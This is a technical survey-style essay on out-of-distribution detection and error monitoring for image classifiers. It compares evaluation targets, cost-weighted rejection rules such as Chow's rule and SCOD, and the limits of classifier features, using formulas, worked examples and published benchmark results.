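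$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_f \\ 1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the six-photograph test, the scope contains Cat 1, Dog 1 and Dog 2. The ideal monitor rejects both aeroplanes and Cat 2, but a perfect OOD detector rejects only the aeroplanes. The OOD detector makes the system less safe by accepting Cat 2. If it also treats a cat in fog as OOD, it may reject a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, which makes the system less available. New classes cannot cause this second fault, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong.

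Guérin and colleagues call the task of imitating the ideal monitor out-of-model-scope detection. The term refers to a way of evaluating monitors. MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score can serve as error monitors without modification, and only the labels used to score them change.

### How bright is out-of-distribution?

One argument for judging detectors by whether they catch the classifier's errors is that the OOD label is ambiguous. Guérin and colleagues raised the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4. A ResNet-34's accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the images got brighter. It is unclear whether the images at factor 2 should count as OOD, because they look different from the training data but the network still labels four out of five correctly. No brightness cutoff separates the images the network gets right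 from those it gets wrong. It recognised one cat even at factor 4, and it called an unaltered frog a ship.

Defining OOD images as those outside the convex hull of the training images (the region that weighted averages of those images fill) doesn't help much either. In high-dimensional spaces, new images almost never lie inside that region, so almost all of the ordinary test set would count as OOD.

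One could instead call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the images at factors 3 and 4 would be OOD, but those at factor 2 would not. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition unambiguous, but it can't be applied to single images, and it already depends on the model.

Advocates of the first view have a fairly good answer to this. They use the label list to decide what is in-distribution, so a brightened image of a cat is in-distribution however bright it gets.

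The error target is also somewhat ambiguous. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their most heavily brightened dog images still shows a dog. If nobody can tell, then $\Omega(x)$ is unclear, and so is whether the classifier made a mistake. The error target therefore needs a labelling protocol, as the first view does.

### What a perfect OOD detector lets through

The argument from errors on known classes doesn't depend on where the boundary lies, and Guérin and colleagues tested it directly. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the ID images with altered brightness, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. They ran the 27 pairings on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, which gave 54 scenarios.

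Since they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. They then scored it as an error monitor. Its recall is the share of the classifier's errors that it rejects, and its precision is the share of its rejections that are classifier errors.

On new classes, precision was necessarily 1, but the median recall over the 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in most of them the perfect detector accepted more than 7% of the classifier's errors. Recall was even lower for the altered images and the attacks. Precision also dropped substantially there, because the classifier labelled many of those images correctly.

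These misses follow from the classifiers' ordinary accuracy. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, used the same pre-trained networks and reported accuracies for the ResNet of 92% on CIFAR-10, 89% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100. If $e$ is the error rate on ID images and $\pi$ is the share of inputs from new classes, the perfect OOD detector has a recall of

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

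The numerator counts the new-class images, which are all errors, and the denominator adds the errors on known classes. This gives the following recalls for different values of $\pi$:

| Share of inputs from new classes | CIFAR-10 (8% errors) | SVHN (11% errors) | CIFAR-100 (27% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The figure of 0.93 therefore reflects how many new-class images the tests contained as well as the limits of OOD detection. When new classes are rare, even a perfect OOD detector would miss most of the classifier's errors, so the argument is stronger than the published figure suggests. The argument is weaker when the classifier rarely errs on known classes.

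### Do the rankings change?

A poor proxy could still be good enough for choosing between monitors if the better OOD detector were usually the better error detector. Guérin and colleagues checked this with six real monitors: Mahalanobis, MSP, energy, MSP and energy each combined with *ReAct*'s clipping of feature values, and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. For each pair of monitors, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one did consistently better than the other across the 54 scenarios. They ran the tests once with the monitors scored on detecting OOD inputs and once with them scored on detecting the classifier's errors.

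Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when monitors were scored on detecting the classifier's errors, but not when they were scored against OOD labels. The benefit of clipping was also easier to see when monitors were scored on errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD experiments don't reliably compare how well monitors catch errors.

That conclusion seems right for these tests, although they pool three kinds of OOD data: new classes, altered images and attacks. Only 18 of the 54 scenarios involve new classes. Someone who defines OOD by the label list would count only those 18 as OOD, and could reasonably ask how the rankings compare on them alone.

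Treating the classifier's errors as the target also led to a small improvement in training. Developers usually fit a monitor to all of the classifier's training data, including images that the classifier gets wrong. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images often appeared as outliers in a two-dimensional map of the features, and they stretched the boxes that Outside-the-Box uses. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the method's mean recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68, though the statistical test showed a slight loss.

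For each monitor that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the one with the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), but left open how a developer would find it. Dang and colleagues, who also count errors, studied that question with 24 monitors and nine kinds of threat. The best thresholds came from tuning on ID data plus examples of the same threat used in the test. Thresholds tuned without such examples did worse, and adding a pool of unrelated threats didn't help. So even when every image has an agreed answer, a developer may be unable to set a good threshold without some idea of what inputs the classifier will receive.

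### The human-centric evaluation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, reached much the same position by a separate route. They say a detector should keep an input when the model's prediction matches human expectations and reject it otherwise. In practice they use the human-assigned label as the expectation, so the detector's task is again to catch the classifier's errors.

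On ImageNet, researchers normally treat the whole validation set as ID, including the images the classifier gets wrong, so a detector is penalized for giving those images low scores. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm, a score that uses the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 and four new-class test sets. MSP's FPR95 was about 28 percentage points worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as ID, but about 17 points better when only the correctly classified ones counted. This is probably because misclassified images tend to have a low MSP, so accepting 95% of an ID set that includes them requires a threshold low enough to let many OOD images through.

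Removing the misclassified images from the test only stops penalising a detector for rejecting them. To reward rejection, Zhu and colleagues defined a detection error rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{correct predictions rejected} + \text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the six-photograph test has a DER of 50%, because the system rejects Dog 2, which it labelled correctly, and accepts Cat 2 and Aeroplane 1. Zhu and colleagues set their thresholds so that either 99% (DER99) or 95% (DER95) of correctly classified training images pass.

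They evaluated nine detection methods on 45 ImageNet classifiers and eight test sets. Four of the sets contained new classes. The others were the ImageNet validation set, a newly collected version of it, a corrupted version, and a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Some of the average DER99 values, in percent, were as follows (lower is better):

| Classifier | MSP | ReAct | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
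|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 73.7 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.6 | 34.8 | 69.2 | 46.7 |
| SENet154 | 28.7 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Swin-B | 25.9 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 25.7 |

The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training images in feature space, and ViM combines features with logits. Zhu and colleagues concluded that no method consistently beat MSP by a significant margin, and that the field may have overestimated its progress since 2016. Some methods did beat MSP in individual tests. ViM was nearly five points better on SENet154, and ReAct was slightly better on ResNet-50 at the looser DER95 threshold, at 20.9% against 22.1%. The averages also weight the eight sets equally, which assumes something about how often new classes turn up.

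The more useful finding may be that a method's performance varied so much across classifiers. The nearest-neighbour score was one of the better methods on SENet154 but a very bad one on ResNet-50. Training also mattered. Distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, improved the nearest-neighbour score by 27 points on a ResNet-50 but made it 9 points worse on DeiT-B. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of classifier as part of the detection method.

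The change of target also appears in other work, such as *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow* (2023), which studies systems that label every pixel of an image and narrows "in-distribution" to correctly classified examples. But the change has not become standard practice. In March 2026, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* still described joint evaluation on ID and OOD inputs as more realistic but under-explored.

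### A target that moves with the model

One objection to this view is that retraining the classifier can change the right answers, such as the one for Cat 2, whereas on the first view they stay the same.

Guérin and colleagues treat the dependence on the classifier as part of the definition, which is reasonable for an engineer judging one particular system. Updating the answer key for a new classifier also takes little work, because it only requires running that classifier on a labelled test set.

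Comparing systems is harder because recall can mislead when the monitors have different errors to catch. Suppose that classifier A makes 20 errors in 100 inputs and its monitor catches 15, while classifier B makes 4 errors and its monitor catches 2. A's monitor has better recall, 75% against 50%, but it misses 5 errors while B's misses only 2.

Counting over all inputs fixes this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Guérin and two of his co-authors from the earlier paper, does this with three measures. Safety gain is the share of all inputs where the classifier is wrong and the monitor rejects its output, residual hazard is the share where the classifier is wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share where the classifier is right and the monitor rejects.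 Residual hazard is 2% for B and 5% for A. With these measures, the moving target doesn't distort the comparison, although one still has to weigh hazard against availability.

### Lucky guesses

At a brightness factor of 4, the ResNet-34 classified 37.9% of the images correctly. The ideal monitor accepts all of these correct outputs, including any that the network got right by luck. Most people would hesitate to call a lucky output safe, because the network misclassifies most similar images.

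One reply is that a realistic test already discourages reliance on luck. If a monitor cannot distinguish the lucky answers from the wrong ones, it can only accept all the images at factor 4 or reject them all. Accepting them lets through errors on 62.1% of the images, while rejecting them loses correct answers on the other 37.9%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, rejection scores better under the error target. A monitor can score well by accepting these images only if it can pick out the correct answers, and then the user is no longer relying on luck alone. This seems to answer most of the objection for evaluation over many images, though a single lucky output still counts as safe.

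Dario and colleagues add a stricter rule. They first specify an operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers built the system, and exclude everything outside it even where the model would have been right. Their application finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and its domain includes clear daylight and a limited range of positions and angles. Within that domain they distinguish an OOD monitor, which looks only at the image, from an error monitor, which looks at the network's internal features or outputs. They judge both by the errors caught. All the figures below are shares of all images in the test:

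| Test images | Wrong without a monitor | OOD monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected | Error monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
| Heaviest fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Heaviest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

On ordinary images, the error monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor while reducing availability less than half as much. Under heavy noise, it missed nearly all the errors, while the OOD monitor caught every one by rejecting every image. In fog, the OOD monitor also rejected most of the images the runway detector handled correctly. Both monitors were simple (the OOD monitor checked only brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), so better ones might give different results. Still, the noise result shows that a monitor built to find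 unfamiliar images can be the better choice even when the only goal is to catch errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) accounts for lucky correct outputs by changing the definition of scope. An input is in scope if the model's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its output has been shown to rely. An input whose representation lacks those features is out of scope, even if the output is correct. A labelled test set is therefore no longer enough to determine what is in scope, since somebody must also establish which features the model uses and which of them are meaningful.

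### After the rejection

On this view, both Cat 2 and the aeroplane should be rejected, but they may need different treatment afterwards. Cat 2 has a correct label, which a person or a second system might recover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives the example of an oddly written 5 that a model classified as a 0. The most similar training images from outside the predicted class were 5s, so a person checking the rejection could find the right label. The aeroplane can't be relabelled this way because none of the model's classes fits it. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) notes that developers can use detected OOD inputs to retrain the model with a new class.

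A defender of the error target can reply that both cases call for the same urgent decision, not to act on the label, and that the rejected inputs can be sorted by cause later. This works when there is time to sort them and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. But sorting them means recognizing new classes, so the first view's task still has to be done at a later stage. The same score may also not work for both steps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that the best rule for rejecting errors on known classes differs from the best rule for rejecting OOD inputs.

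The reply is weaker when the goal is to find new classes. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists new species and emerging topics among the targets of novelty detection. Suppose a biologist's classifier mislabels 990 photographs of known species and also receives 10 of an undescribed one. A perfect error monitor returns all 1,000 without distinguishing them, so somebody has to sort them before the biologist can use them. A perfect detector of new classes returns only the 10.

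Guérin and colleagues make their argument about safety-critical systems, where it holds up well, but a biologist's search lies outside that setting. Yet they urge the whole OOD detection community, in their conclusion, to concentrate on inputs that lead to wrong predictions. That advice would leave out people like the biologist, who value an unfamiliar class as a discovery.

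## Third view: the task is well defined once costs and frequencies are stated

The biologist looking for new species and the engineer guarding against errors assign different costs to the same mistakes. On the third view, their tasks are equally valid, and each is well defined once they state what every kind of mistake costs and how often OOD inputs arrive.

Xia and Bouganis call the combined problem selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data, or SCOD. They credit an earlier benchmark by Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) with the idea of rejecting ID errors and OOD inputs together. That benchmark treated the two kinds of mistake as equally serious and did not specify what fraction of the inputs were OOD. SCOD makes both the relative seriousness of the mistakes and the fraction of OOD inputs explicit.

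### The SCOD formulation

Xia and Bouganis define OOD by the label list and mix the two sources as Fang and colleagues do, with a share $\pi$ of the inputs OOD. (Xia and Bouganis write $\alpha$ for the ID share, so $\pi = 1-\alpha$.)

They then assign each accepted input a loss of 0 if it is ID and correctly classified, $\beta$ if it is ID and misclassified, and $1-\beta$ if it is OOD, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be rescaled to 1 for an accepted ID error and $c = (1-\beta)/\beta$ for an accepted OOD input. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 makes the two mistakes equally bad, and setting it to 0.1 makes an accepted OOD input nine times as bad as an accepted ID error.

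With these losses, the selective risk becomes

$$R = \frac{(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{accepted and mislabelled}) + \pi c\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})}{(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{accepted}) + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})}$$

In the six-photograph test, a threshold of 0.75 accepts two correctly labelled photographs, the mislabelled Cat 2 and one aeroplane, so the risk is $(1+c)/4$, which is 0.5 when $c=1$ and 1.5 when $c=5$.

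Rejecting Cat 2 has no cost of its own in this formula. Researchers often try to separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image from uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant training data. Xia and Bouganis point out that this distinction matters less in SCOD. A system that will reject the input in either case doesn't need to distinguish the two.

But the formula also assigns no cost to rejecting Cat 1, which is the same fault as in OpenOOD's Definition 2. The formulation therefore needs a way to discourage rejection. Xia and Bouganis compare systems at a fixed acceptance rate, for example where 95% of the correctly labelled ID inputs pass. Another way is to assign a cost to rejection, which leads directly to the best possible rule.

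### From Chow's rule to the best rejection rule

For ID inputs alone, the answer goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $r$, which might stand for the time of a person who looks at the photograph instead. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is wrong. Accepting the label costs $e(x)$ on average and rejecting it costs $r$, so the system should reject when

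$$e(x) > r$$

If a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the label "cat" has an error probability of 0.3. The system should reject the photograph if the rejection cost $r$ is 0.2 and accept it if $r$ is 0.4. With two classes, the more probable label has an error probability of at most 0.5, so the system should never reject when $r$ is 0.5 or higher.

Now let OOD inputs arrive as well. Write $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for how probable the input is under each source. Weighting each source by how often it supplies an input gives the expected cost of each decision, up to a common factor:

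$$\text{accept: } (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,c \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,r$$

Here rejecting an ID input costs $r$ whether or not its label was correct, and rejecting an OOD input costs nothing. Dividing both sides by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule. The system should reject when

$$e(x) + \frac{\pi c}{1-\pi}\,L(x) > r, \qquad L(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

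The likelihood ratio $L(x)$ is how many times more probable the input is under the OOD source than under the ID source. The error probability $e(x)$ is the chance that the label is wrong if the input is ID. If the ID source could never produce the input, the system should reject it.

To illustrate how the two terms work together, suppose a classifier receives photographs, 10% of which are OOD. Rejecting a photograph costs 0.3, and accepting an OOD one costs five times as much as misclassifying an accepted ID one. The factor in front of $L(x)$ is then about 0.56.

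| Photograph | $e(x)$ | $L(x)$ | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture of a cat | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | accept |
| Cat that looks like a dog | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 | reject |
| Aeroplane | 0.10 | 20 | 11.2 | reject |
| Blurred dog that could be a fox | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 | reject |

For the blurred dog, neither the risk of a wrong label nor the risk that the animal is a fox is large enough to justify rejection by itself, but together they exceed the cost of rejecting. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, the left side would fall to about 0.22 and the system should accept the photograph.

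So the right decision about one photograph depends on how often foxes and aeroplanes appear in the others. Doctors reason the same way when they treat a patient with a borderline test result during an epidemic but order a second test at other times. This may seem odd to someone who holds the first view, in which the correct answer depends only on the image and the label list.

Dropping either term gives one of the older tasks. If no OOD inputs arrive, or if accepting them does no harm, the second term disappears and Chow's rule is left. This is ordinary selective classification. If mislabelling an ID input costs nothing, the first term disappears and the system should reject when

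$$L(x) > \frac{r\,(1-\pi)}{\pi c}$$

This is pure OOD detection. The costs and the OOD share now affect only the threshold, so two users with different costs can share one score and set different thresholds. They can't in general do that for SCOD, because the costs also affect which inputs to reject first, as well as how many to reject. In the table, the cat that looks like a dog has a higher total than the blurred dog when the factor in front of $L(x)$ is 0.56, but a lower total when the factor is above 0.8.

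The rule therefore depends on the OOD share and the cost ratio only through the product $\pi c/(1-\pi)$. A user whose inputs are 10% OOD at a cost ratio of 9 needs the same rule as one whose inputs are 50% OOD at a cost ratio of 1, provided that rejection has the same cost for both.

### The same rule under different limits

Few users could say in numbers how bad a rejection is. They are more likely to know how many rejected photographs their staff can check, or how many good photographs they can accept losing. Two groups have worked out the best rule under such limits.

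*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) limits the share of all inputs that the system may reject. Within that limit, it minimises a weighted sum of accepted ID errors and accepted OOD inputs. The limit works like a penalty $r$ on each rejection, raised until the system stays within the limit. The penalty also applies to rejected OOD inputs, such as an aeroplane, because somebody has to look at those too, so $c-r$ replaces $c$. The change is slight when accepting an OOD input is far worse than rejecting one. When $c$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.3, it reduces the weight on the likelihood ratio by 30%.

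Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, set a minimum acceptance rate $t$ for ID inputs instead. They give weight $1-a$ to the error rate among accepted ID inputs and weight $a$ to the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts. The best threshold $\lambda$ is then whatever value lets the required share of ID inputs through. (If many inputs tie exactly at the threshold, the system may have to accept some of them at random.)

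| What limits rejection | Reject when |
|---|---|
| Each rejected ID input costs $r$ | $e(x) + \frac{\pi c}{1-\pi}L(x) > r$ |
| Narasimhan and colleagues: a budget for all rejections, equivalent to a price $r$ on each | $e(x) + \frac{\pi(c-r)}{1-\pi}L(x) > r$ |
| Franc and colleagues: a minimum acceptance rate $t$ for ID inputs | $e(x) + \frac{a\,t}{1-a}L(x) > \lambda$ |

On a plot of $e(x)$ against $L(x)$, each of these rules corresponds to a straight line and rejects the inputs beyond it. The line is perpendicular to the $e(x)$ axis for a pure error detector and to the $L(x)$ axis for a pure OOD detector. Franc and colleagues conclude that detectors built on a single score are not optimal for SCOD. Separate derivations arrive at the same form of rule, which is good evidence that the form doesn't depend on the details of the formulation, although the line's slope and position do.

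The rule also explains why no fixed threshold on MSP can be right in general. MSP estimates $1-e(x)$, so the rule is equivalent to rejecting an input when its MSP falls below $1-r$ plus the likelihood-ratio term. This threshold is higher for inputs that are more likely to be OOD. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example with ten classes, one of which was missing from the training data. If the nine known classes are equally likely for a photograph, its MSP is one ninth whether the chance that it shows the tenth class is 5% or 95%, so a system that uses only MSP has to treat both cases alike.

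Both groups also prove that the best classifier to combine with these rules is the one that would be best if every input were ID. When all wrong labels are equally bad, it picks the most probable known class. The costs and the OOD share affect only which labels the system withholds. In theory, then, accuracy and detection don't conflict, because one can choose the best classifier first and the rejection rule afterwards. Real networks have limited capacity and often use the same features for both tasks, so training for one may still harm the other.

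### Two systems and one reversal

Stating the costs can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a classifier receives 100 ID inputs, 80 of which it labels correctly, and 100 OOD inputs. Two systems each add a different rejection method to this classifier.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled ID inputs rejected (of 80) | 5 | 5 |
| Mislabelled ID inputs rejected (of 20) | 20 | 5 |
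| OOD inputs rejected (of 100) | 70 | 75 |

System B is the better pure OOD detector. It catches 75% of the OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 10% of the ID inputs, while system A catches 70% and raises false alarms on 25%. But 20 of A's 25 false alarms are photographs that the classifier mislabelled. Both systems deliver the same 75 correct answers, but A accepts 30 inputs that it should have rejected, all of them OOD, while B accepts 40 (15 ID errors and 25 OOD inputs). With equal costs, A is therefore better at SCOD.

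A weight $w$ on each OOD input can reflect the harm of accepting it or how common such inputs are. A's total becomes $30w$ and B's becomes $15 + 25w$, so B is better only when $w > 3$. For these systems, $w = \pi c/(1-\pi)$. If 10% of inputs are OOD, B is therefore better only when accepting an OOD input is more than 27 times as bad as accepting an ID error. If 1% are OOD, the ratio must exceed 297. A is probably the right choice in many applications, even though a standard OOD benchmark would rank B first.

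The crossing point also depends on how the costs are combined. If $w$ stands for frequency, the selective risk of Xia and Bouganis gives the same crossing point of 3. If $w$ stands for harm, selective risk favours B from about 1.9 upwards. At a weight of 2.5, A's accepted mistakes cost 75 in total and B's cost 77.5, but the average cost per accepted input is 0.71 for A and 0.67 for B. B's average is lower only because B accepts 115 inputs and A accepts 105, and the ten extra inputs are all mistakes. Dividing by the number of accepted inputs can therefore make a system score better when it accepts more low-cost mistakes. When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the total seems a better guide to what a user will lose.

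The penalty for rejecting ID inputs also matters. If each rejection has a penalty of $r$, A is penalized for 25 rejections and B for 10, and the crossing point moves to $3(1-r)$. At $r = 1$, rejecting Cat 2 is as bad as calling it a dog, and B wins for any positive weight on OOD inputs, as in the pure OOD comparison. If only wrong decisions about the classifier's output count, and all are equally bad, A wins, as someone who wants to catch errors would expect. The first two views thus correspond to different penalties in the same calculation. This is probably the best argument for the third view, since it turns a dispute about what the task really is into a question that a user can answer.

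Similar reversals appear in measured results. Narasimhan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and used SVHN's house numbers as the OOD inputs. In one comparison, they tested MSP against a method that trains the network with an extra "reject" output, using a sample of unlabelled, mostly OOD images. They scored each method by the area under a curve of cost-weighted risk against the share of inputs rejected, where lower is better.

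| OOD share in the test | Cost ratio $c$ | MSP | Extra "reject" output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.261 | 0.296 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.318 | 0.287 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.350 | 0.282 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.171 | 0.175 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.501 | 0.460 |

MSP is better when the costs are equal, and the extra output is better when an accepted OOD input costs three or nine times as much. At a cost ratio of 3, the two are practically tied when a quarter of the inputs are OOD, and the extra output is ahead when the share is larger. The weights differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable. Reporting any single row as the result would mean choosing costs and frequencies without stating that choice.

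### Is one cost ratio enough?

The single number $c$ treats every accepted OOD input as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If a classifier that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous is given a species it wasn't trained on, labelling it "edible" could kill someone, while labelling it "poisonous" wastes a meal at most.

Franc and colleagues allow unequal costs for different wrong labels on ID inputs, but their cost for accepting an OOD input doesn't depend on the label either. The derivation above still works if that cost does depend on the label, since it only compares the expected cost of each possible action. However, labelling and rejection can then no longer be treated separately. If a mushroom is probably an edible known species but might be a new one, "poisonous" can have a lower expected cost than "edible", even though "edible" is more likely to be correct. The task is still well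 defined, but the user has to supply a table of costs, and the best labels depend on what the OOD inputs are.

The average cost also doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. Narasimhan and colleagues warn that their own methods may improve overall performance while reducing it on small subgroups, and they cite earlier evidence that rejecting low-confidence inputs can widen existing gaps in accuracy. A user who cares about these gaps needs to add a further requirement.

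### When nobody knows the frequencies

The more serious objection is that users can't state everything the view requires. Xia and Bouganis themselves say that a practitioner can set the relative cost freely, but has no control over the OOD share and probably knows very little about it. Franc and colleagues add that the share often changes over time. The likelihood ratio is even harder to state, because it requires knowing how probable each possible image is under a source that nobody has sampled. In the example, A caught 70 OOD inputs and B caught 75, but A might catch more than B on a different set of OOD inputs.

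Part of the answer is that an unknown quantity can still have a definite value. A bet on a bent coin is well defined even if nobody has measured the bend, and counting the results afterwards shows who chose better. Similarly, a system's operator could label a month of inputs and calculate which of two systems would have had the lower total cost. This reply works for a completed month in a particular place, but it is weaker for a general ranking of methods, where Bitterwolf and colleagues doubted that any true distribution of OOD inputs exists.

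A user may also not need to know the exact share of OOD inputs. With a cost ratio of 5, system A is better than system B whenever that share is below 37.5%, so a user who is confident that it lies between 1% and 20% can choose A. Xia and Bouganis tested methods over such ranges by varying the OOD share and the relative cost separately. MSP did best where ID errors dominated the risk, and other methods matched or overtook it as OOD inputs became more important.

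In their own tests with other shares and costs, Narasimhan and colleagues found that one of their three proposed methods always came first. But the winner was not always the same one. On house numbers it was one method at every share and cost they tried, and on resized photographs of scenes it was always another. Ranges may therefore deal better with uncertainty about how many OOD inputs will come than with uncertainty about what they will look like. (The share is also something one can estimate from a record of deployment inputs, if some kinds of input are certain to be ID. Such inputs make up a smaller fraction of the deployed mixture than of the training data, and the shortfall gives the OOD share.)

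A more cautious approach is to prepare for the worst case. This is easy for the OOD share, because expected cost is linear in the share, so the worst case lies at one end of the range. At a cost ratio of 5, if the share is at most 20%, accepted mistakes cost up to 30 per 100 inputs for A and 37 for B, so A is better in the worst case. If the share might reach 50%, the maximums are 75 and 70, and B is better in the worst case even though A has the lower cost over most of the range. The choice therefore depends mainly on the upper limit chosen for the share.

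The worst case over OOD sources is much less useful. For any system that accepts some images, one can imagine a source whose images all fall in the accepted region, so that every OOD input is accepted. The worst case is therefore the same for all such systems and can't help anyone choose between them. Franc and colleagues prove a related result, that no method learning only from ID data can guarantee near-optimal performance for every source. A worst-case comparison makes sense only over a limited list of sources, which someone has to choose.

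Fixing a constraint is the neatest way to avoid needing $\pi$, the unknown share of inputs that are OOD. Franc and colleagues prefer to set a minimum acceptance rate for ID inputs because neither this constraint nor the quantities they minimise involve $\pi$. The usual threshold, set so that 95% of ID data pass, meets such a requirement and will still meet it if the number of OOD aeroplanes doubles.

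However, the constraint does not keep the number of rejections steady. Suppose a system receives 1,000 photographs a day, accepts 95% of the ID ones, and rejects 75% of the OOD ones, sending all rejected photographs to staff. If 1% of the photographs are OOD, staff receive about 57 a day. If 20% are OOD, they receive 190. A limit on total rejections would prevent this overload, but the system would then have to lower its threshold and accept more OOD inputs as they became more common. Franc and colleagues accept that both formulations are well defined and that the choice between them depends on the application.

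A user who thinks in terms of harm per accepted input still needs some idea of the OOD share $\pi$ to choose the weight $a$ sensibly, even though the formula no longer contains $\pi$. Setting $a$ to 0.5 and requiring 90% of ID inputs to pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9. To minimise expected cost at that acceptance rate, the multiplier should be $\pi c/(1-\pi)$. A weight of 0.5 is therefore right for a cost ratio $c$ of 0.9 if half the inputs are OOD, 8.1 if a tenth are, and about 89 if one in a hundred is. Under all these constraints, the best rule still contains $L(x)$, whose value depends on what the OOD inputs look like.

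## Fourth view: a classifier trained only on known classes is asked the wrong question

Under the third view, the best rule combines the probability $e(x)$ that a label is wrong with the likelihood ratio $L(x)$. A classifier for cats and dogs gives a direct estimate of $e(x)$, but its training data contain nothing about $L(x)$, because $L(x)$ depends on an out-of-distribution source that none of the data came from.

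Li and colleagues therefore object to the usual way of building detectors. They think it is sensible to ask whether an input comes from a different distribution, but they argue that a classifier's features and its uncertainty about the class measure something else, and that a better formula for the score can't fix this. (The 2025 ICML conference version was a position paper with a more exact title, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*.) If they are right, people could agree on which images are OOD and how bad each mistake is, and still be unable to learn a good detector from photographs of cats and dogs.

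### Features that do not separate

One of their examples is a network trained to tell cars from trucks. A dog looks like neither, but training doesn't require the network to learn what sets dogs apart, and a dog may share the features the network uses to recognise trucks. Zhao and Cao (2023), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe the same tendency more generally, saying that deep networks use information closely related to the labels and discard information only weakly related to them.

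Suppose images of a dog and a truck produce identical features, $h(x) = h(x')$. Then every score that depends only on the features is the same for both images. This includes MSP and the energy score, because they depend only on the logits, which the network computes from the features.

Li and colleagues tested a case close to this. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it labelled with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In a second test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

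They chose these cases to show that the failure can happen, so the cases are little evidence of how common it is. To measure it on larger classifiers, they used four ImageNet networks (two ResNets and two vision transformers, or ViTs, a newer design) and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to separate ID features from OOD features, and tested it on held-out features of both kinds. An ordinary detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's remaining error (one minus its AUROC) as irreducible for any method that uses those features. On the harder sets, the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups.

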